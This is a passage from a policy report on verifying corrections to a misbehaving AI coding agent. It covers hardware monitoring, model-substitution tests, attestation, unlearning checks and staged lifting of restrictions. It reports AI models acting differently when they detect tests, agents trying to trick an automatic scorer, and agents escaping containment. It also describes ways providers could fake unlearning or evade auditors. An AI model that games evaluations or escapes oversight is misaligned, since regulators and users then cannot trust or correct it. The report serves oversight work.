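| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Partly ready; some versions are already common, but a determined provider could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and secured machines check whether the declared work adds up to it | Research |
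| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, if the inspector has legal access to staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information from people, networks and communications | Unsuitable for an ordinary regulator |

Baker and colleagues consider the layers "largely independent" and believe that a full version of each could verify compliance alone. This may be too optimistic. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the few employees who know about a violation stay loyal. Network taps and analog sensors would both probably rely on trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers concede that it will probably be possible to circumvent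 all three technical layers until research advances considerably.

The technical layers also measure things that don't reveal most commercial breaches. One stray session in 100,000 makes no visible difference to a data centre's power use. Sensors would be more useful after a regulator had ordered a withdrawal. If the coding agent had been using 30 percent of a data centre's computing capacity, and power use didn't fall after its supposed shutdown, an inspector would have good reason to ask what was still running.

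### Where hardware controls stop working

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight proposals for international agreements, including Baker's, by the problem they address. (A GPU is the type of chip that runs most advanced AI.) The authors distinguish three problems:

1. Preventing escape: chips in monitored facilities must not do forbidden work. Measures include inspectors, cameras, chip features and remote off switches.
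2. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: new chips must go to monitored facilities. Measures include tracking chips from the factory and controlling exports.
3. Detecting hidden capacity: inspectors must find chips that are already outside the system. Measures include satellite images, power records and informants.

They find that the proposals concentrate on preventing escape, although detecting hidden capacity becomes impractical sooner as violations require less computing. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI located facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Tracking new chips is easier because very few companies can make them or the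 machines that produce them.

Hidden capacity is a minor concern for the coding agent, because a provider that sells to banks has to advertise and its customers know where to find it. It is a more serious concern for models with published weights, because running a copy may take only a few chips, far too few for a satellite to detect. The taxonomy also leaves out ordinary consumer chips, which can run smaller models.

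Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about chips inside monitored facilities because, as a last resort, an operator can cut the power to all of them from one place. But they assess only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal obstacles. Cutting the power to a commercial data centre would also disconnect every other customer, so a regulator would rarely dare to do it over one misbehaving agent.

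A regulator that had to monitor the coding agent today would get the most from network records that the provider can't edit, reports from website owners, a protected channel for employees and the right to interview them. It could use security features in the chips to confirm which version of the agent is running. Network taps and power sensors belong in pilot projects for now, preferably at facilities where a false alarm wouldn't interrupt essential services such as banking.

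## Verifying the correction and lifting the restrictions

Suppose the coding agent has lost its internet access, and the provider reports that a corrected version is ready. Before restoring access, the regulator must find out whether the provider installed the correction on the machines that serve customers, whether the correction works, and whether it will still be there in six months. Each question needs separate evidence, because a filter can be running but ineffective, or it can work well in March and be removed by the June update.

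### Is the corrected version the one customers get?

Outsiders can't verify the correction from the provider's published documents alone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models. Most of the nine publish safety evaluations, but none of the companies publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering customers is the one that was evaluated. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or some competitive uses, which could discourage outsiders from running their own tests.

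An outsider who sees only the answers can still compare them with a reference copy. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, send ordinary prompts to a service and calculate how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The score for an answer is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is how surprising token *t* is to the claimed model, *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. Honest services run the same model with different settings, above all a different "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. The test therefore first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

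The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 honest services. In simulations where providers answered one request in ten with a different model, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total.

One of the failures closely resembles the case a regulator cares about most, in which a provider quietly keeps serving the uncorrected agent. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers, the chance of detection never exceeded 7 percent. The preprint comes from a company, TokenRhythm. It also reports that an older method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected nothing at this substitution rate, but that finding rests on the company's own adaptation of the method.

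A provider could also cheat on the test by recognising an auditor's questions and sending only those to the right model, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* An auditor should therefore use ordinary customer accounts and prompts that look like real work.

The comparison is much more precise when the provider cooperates. A model picks each token partly at random, but in *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so both should pick nearly the same tokens. In their experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched, and the method could tell a model from a heavily compressed copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small changes, such as a slightly higher temperature, were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips.

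Both methods need a trusted copy of the model. A competitor or customer can rarely get one for a closed model, but the European Commission can demand the weights. A regulator could also make sharing the seed a condition of getting internet access back.

### Attestation

Attestation is technical proof of which software or model is running on a machine. Part of the processor is sealed off from the rest of the machine and from its owner. When a program loads there, the hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program. It then signs the hash with a key that the owner can't extract. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

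In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied this to the safeguards around an agent, which is close to what the address filter needs. They loaded a public safeguard into the sealed area and ran the agent's answers through it. They then made 210 attempts to tamper with the safeguard's code, the signed certificate or the answer, and the check caught every one. Responses took about 34 percent longer.

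The researchers warn that attestation doesn't prove a system is safe. One safeguard they tested caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and attestation would certify it just as it would a perfect one. For the coding agent, the regulator would learn that the approved filter was running, but not whether the agent could get around it.

Attestation can also link a test result to the model that customers later use. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor's tests run inside the sealed area, and each customer can get a signed statement that their answers come from the tested model. The prototype cost 21.7 times as much as running a model on ordinary AI chips, mainly because it used general-purpose processors. Cost is now a weaker objection. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown on AI chips with built-in protection at under 7 percent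 for a small model and close to zero for a larger one. *KNOX* (2026) goes further by tying every output to a hash of the model's weights, so that a provider can't swap in another model between checks.

Commercial services generally don't offer this kind of proof yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google sells sealed machines but doesn't provide the proof for its hosted Gemini models. It expects that providers could meet a legal requirement for it within two or three years.

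The main weakness of attestation is that people with physical access to a machine have defeated the protection, and the provider or its hosting company has that access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. Baker and colleagues, who would use similar chip features to check international agreements, also concede that much of the technology has not been built or has not been rigorously tested. Attestation is therefore good evidence against an honest mix-up of versions or casual cheating, but the regulator should combine it with unannounced inspections of the machines to guard against a provider determined to deceive.

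### Logs and code

An inspector can also read the filter's code and check the logs to see whether the filter was on. The method of Alamdari and colleagues checks logs against formal rules and identifies where the violation arose, so the inspector can show the provider exactly when the agent connected while the filter was down.

Outside parties can verify a correction only if the records still exist. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) note in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but logs for a minimum of only six months. A provider may also retire a model before anyone has examined it. An order should therefore require the provider to keep the logs, the corrected version and the faulty version until the restrictions end. The faulty version is useful as a control, because a test that never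 detects its breaches proves little about the corrected version.

### Was the data or ability really removed?

When a court or agency orders a company to delete data from a model, somebody has to check the model as well as the company's storage. Retraining without the data would be the cleanest solution, but it is expensive, so companies may try machine unlearning instead. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), exact unlearning, which would leave a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the data, isn't computationally feasible for large language models. Less computationally demanding methods may only suppress the behaviour and leave traces that a careful prompt can bring out.

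*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows how easily a company could fake the removal of data from a model. In one attack, the company leaves the model unchanged and adds a gate in front of it. When somebody asks about an item on the deletion list, the gate returns the sort of answer the model would give about an item it had never seen. Tests based only on the answers accepted such fakes about 97 percent of the time.

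Their alternative compares how the original and modified models internally represent each deleted item. It measures how far the representation has moved, whether the item still has the same neighbours, and whether the change is larger than for similar items the company was allowed to keep. This method was 98.9 percent accurate when the request covered a whole category and 94.9 percent for individual items, and it rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes. But the models tested were image classifiers, which are much simpler than a coding agent. The verifier also needs both models and has to trust the machine that runs them.

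A verifier can check whether a language model has lost knowledge by trying to restore it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger took facts that models had supposedly unlearned, retrained the models on some of them, and asked about the others. Existing unlearning methods failed this test, with models recovering 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning on the facts left out of the retraining. If the coding agent had learned a website's private code, a verifier could retrain a copy of the agent on half the code and see whether it could complete the rest. The same approach works for a dangerous ability. If a few hours of training restore the ability, the provider has only hidden it, which matters most if anyone outside the company can retrain the model.

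### Does the correction work?

The coding agent used to stray in about one session in 100,000. The regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that the corrected version does so less often. If the agent strays with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test has to be long enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

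For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the regulator needs about 300,000 sessions without a breach.

That assumes the monitor catches every breach. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the required number of clean sessions rises to 3/(*pd*), or about 500,000 for a monitor that catches 60 percent. If the regulator stopped at 300,000 with that monitor, an uncorrected agent would pass 17 percent of the time. The 60 percent is an estimate, perhaps from planting harmless test breaches, so a cautious regulator might assume 50 percent and ask for 600,000 sessions.

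A stray session during the test doesn't have to mean failure, but the test must then be longer:

| Breaches caught during the test | Sessions needed, perfect monitor | Sessions needed, monitor that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 470,000 | 790,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1,050,000 |

The regulator should choose the row before the test begins. If the provider may extend the test each time the agent strays, it gets several chances to pass, and the result no longer carries 95 percent confidence. The shortest test can also reject a good correction. An agent that strays once in a million sessions, a tenth as often as before, would still fail the 500,000-session test about a quarter of the time.

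Half a million sessions is two weeks of the agent's normal traffic, so the provider can run them on a test copy fairly quickly. An outside tester would need enough capacity to do the same. When the European Commission orders access to a model, it can specify the speed and throughput that the provider must supply.

The calculation also depends on test sessions resembling real ones. Eight of the ten monthly breaches came from one bank, which ran only 20,000 sessions, a rate of about 1 in 2,500. With a perfect monitor, 7,500 sessions without a breach would be enough to show that the bank's rate had fallen. For the remaining customers, whose rate was about 1 in 490,000, the regulator would need nearly 1.5 million. A test that mixes all customers in proportion would contain only 10,000 sessions like the bank's in every 500,000, so it makes more sense to test heavily where breaches have occurred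 before.

### When the system recognises the test

These numbers mean little if the agent behaves differently during tests. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of the test sessions and keeps to the list in all of them. Then 500,000 clean sessions count as only 50,000, and with the 60 percent monitor they rule out only rates above 1 in 10,000. An agent that strayed three times as often as before the correction would still pass about 40 percent of the time. If it recognises every test, no number of clean sessions can show that the correction worked.

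Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that did this. When the software detected signs of a laboratory test, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still, it switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven.

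Volkswagen's next steps are even more relevant to corrective measures. It told regulators that a software update would solve the problem and began a recall in December 2014. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen later admitted in a criminal case that the update had helped cars detect tests from the steering wheel's angle. It confessed to the cheating only in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its new models.

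Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, so a provider might submit misleading results in good faith. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody was probably testing them, and further experiments showed that this belief made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

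The incidents of 2026 support the same conclusion, since one of Anthropic's models responded to clues about authorisation and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to trick the automatic scorer. Even if the provider is honest, a regulator that uses a fixed set of obvious tests risks passing an agent that then breaks the rules in deployment, as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road.

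The tester can replay real sessions, including those in which the agent breached its terms, so that the test looks like ordinary work. The tester can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Running the faulty version through the same test is probably the most useful check. If the monitor catches 60 percent of cases, an agent that strays once in 100,000 sessions should produce about three alarms in 500,000. If the faulty agent produces none, the test probably differs from real use in some important way, and the corrected agent's clean result is weak evidence that the correction worked. Finally, the tester needs to check the agent under real conditions by letting a few customers use it with internet access and watching the hosting company's records.

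### Will it stay in place?

A correction that works can stop working when the provider changes something else. Customers often request a model by a name that stays the same while the model behind it changes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but DeepSeek has used it for several versions of the model. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list of which version each name currently refers to. Providers can also change the system prompt, a safety filter or the rules for sending requests to different models, without changing the model itself.

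The problem is worse with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models sold through three unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to companies such as OpenAI and Google. Eleven failed an identity test. One model answered 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through its official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers chose well-known services in an unregulated market, so the figures don't describe official providers. The paper also warns that a service may pass a check today and run something else next month, which applies beyond this market.

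The regulator should approve an exact version of the coding agent's model, filter and settings, and require notice before any of them changes. Automatic attestation could confirm the version each time the software loads. A small change might require repeating only the tests for the bank's sessions, but a new underlying model should go through the full test again.

A company can also return to its old habits once the regulator stops monitoring it, and checking a hash won't detect that. Two long restrictions in other industries show how regulators have judged whether a company had really changed.

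### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until its controls were adequate. The bank could continue all its business in the meantime.

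From the start, the order set conditions for lifting the cap. The bank had to write plans to improve board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve to approve them, carry them out and undergo an outside review of the result. The Federal Reserve's governors would then vote on whether to lift the cap. In 2018 the bank expected the cap to be lifted the following year. The governors lifted it on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after the order, once they had concluded from the work of Federal Reserve supervisors and the outside review that the bank had met the conditions. They left the order's other requirements in force.

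The cap had two strengths that an AI regulator could copy. Anyone could see from the bank's accounts whether it was complying, and every year of delay cost the bank more in lost growth, so delay favored the regulator. The Federal Reserve could also make narrow exceptions. In 2020 it stopped counting certain emergency pandemic loans to small businesses toward the cap, but didn't let the bank keep the profit from them.

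The conditions for lifting the cap were much vaguer than the cap itself. Whether risk management is "effective" is a judgement, and outsiders found it hard to tell whether the bank spent seven years failing to improve or the supervisors kept asking for more. There is some evidence that the bank was failing to improve. In December 2022, with the cap still in place, the US consumer finance regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. The case also shows that a limit on growth doesn't stop a company from harming its existing customers.

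### Boeing's production limit

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Boeing employees had removed them, and the company couldn't produce a record of that work. On 24 January the FAA, the US aviation regulator, refused to let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX, which in practice limited output to 38 aircraft a month.

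The FAA audited the factory and gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan. They then agreed on six measures of the factory's performance, including employees' proficiency, shortages of parts, the hours spent redoing faulty work and the number of jobs still unfinished when an aircraft left the factory. Boeing supplied much of the data, but FAA inspectors also worked on the production lines. In October 2025, after inspectors reviewed the lines, the FAA raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month.

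In 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA withdrew Boeing's right to issue the final safety certificate for each 737 MAX. It gave back part of this right in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An AI regulator could similarly have the provider and an outside monitor review the coding agent's alarms in alternate weeks. If the provider dismissed many more alarms in its weeks than the monitor did in its own, the regulator would know that it had handed back control too early.

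The US Justice Department relied much more on the company. In January 2021 Boeing settled a charge that it had deceived the FAA about software involved in the two crashes, agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion and to improve its compliance programme for three years. The department didn't impose an independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress. The door panel blew out two days before the three-year period ended.

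In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, carry out and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this. The finding concerned fraud controls, not the missing bolts. Nobody outside the company had publicly reported on those controls during the three years. In December 2024 a judge rejected a plea deal that would have imposed an independent monitor. The case ended in November 2025 after a new agreement under which Boeing hired a compliance consultant instead.

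The FAA's method looks better than the other two. Its measures were specific enough for Boeing to work towards, its inspectors could check them on the spot, and it lifted its restrictions gradually. Its weakness is that a company can learn to score well on six measures without fixing the underlying problems. The inspectors' observations and the aircraft that come back with faults would reveal this.

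### Pauses that the companies ended themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused risky work in 2026 and decided for themselves when to resume.

| Pause | What the company did | Restart | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 July | Took a compromised server offline and stopped its cyber tests | 7 July | Agents began to break into Hugging Face on 11 July |
| OpenAI, August | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | 28 August for the largest run | An agent in a training run escaped on 20 September |
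| OpenAI, September | Paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and added safeguards | 1 October | No later escape on the public record so far |
| Anthropic, summer | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks | Not clear from outside | No later intrusion on the public record so far |

An OpenAI agent escaped again soon after a restart on two occasions, once within four days and once within 23 days. The September escape did little harm and may have had a different cause from the earlier ones, so it doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake. The July restart is harder to defend, because the staff who resumed the tests didn't understand the extent of the earlier warnings.

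OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, both from around the end of August, describe the companies' summer pauses. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. That is a weaker criterion than the FAA's, because an outsider can't check whether a company is confident. A testable version might require that outside specialists spend a week trying to get an agent out of containment and fail, and that the automatic stop works in ten drills out of ten.

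Both companies take risk seriously. Their pauses were expensive, and no regulator had ordered them. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. A company can act within hours on information that a regulator might need weeks to obtain, so it should keep the right to pause on its own. It is less suited to deciding alone when to resume, because it loses money every day it waits, its competitors may be catching up, and the people who judge the repair are often the people who made it. The same problem arose when governments restored access to Grok largely on its developer's assurances.

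An outside check needn't take long. If the embedded assessors OpenAI named in November had already been in place in October, they could have confirmed a short list of conditions before the restart.

### A staged return for the coding agent

The regulator could restore the coding agent's internet access in four stages. The external monitor collects the evidence, the hosting company supplies its own network records, and the regulator decides. The provider doesn't choose the test sessions. The monitor is assumed to catch 60 percent of breaches, and the figures are illustrative.

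| Stage | Who has internet access | What must hold before the next stage | Back to the previous stage if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | No customers | Attestation matches the approved version; 500,000 test sessions without a breach; the faulty version fails the same test | – |
| 2. Trial | Customers with 50,000 sessions a month, including some of the bank's | 30 days without a breach; logs match the hosting company's records | The monitor confirms one breach |
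| 3. Half | Customers with 500,000 sessions a month | 30 days with at most one breach; the provider has cleared or acted on every alarm in time | It confirms two breaches in 30 days |
| 4. Full | All customers | Six months below the trigger; then ordinary supervision | It confirms three breaches in 30 days |

The second stage is meant to reveal an agent that behaves well only in tests, and to find practical faults before they affect everyone. It is too small to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000, so even an uncorrected agent would probably get through it without triggering an alarm.

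An agent with full access loses it only after three breaches in a month, which allows for some bad luck. If one breach were enough, an agent that breaches its terms once in a million sessions would lose access in 45 percent of months, and the provider would have little to gain from improving it. With the trigger set at three, that agent loses access in about 2 percent of months, while an agent that has gone back to breaching its terms ten times a month loses it in 94 percent. A single breach still leads to a notice under the enforcement ladder, and the provider has to correct the fault.

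Some events should immediately end internet access for every customer, whatever the stage. These include an attested version that doesn't match the approved one, missing logs, an unannounced change to the model or the filter, and a materially false statement to the regulator. After any of these, the evidence for the earlier stages may no longer apply, and the provider would have to start again from the test copy.

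The regulator needs a deadline too, so that the provider doesn't wait for years as Wells Fargo did. It could have 14 days after each report from the monitor to approve the next stage or name the condition the provider hasn't met. If nothing goes wrong, the test copy takes about two weeks, the trial and the half stage take a month each, and the three decisions take up to six weeks. All customers would then have internet access again after about four months. The provider can shorten this schedule by improving the monitor. If the monitor caught 90 percent of breaches, the first test would need about 330,000 sessions instead of 500,000.
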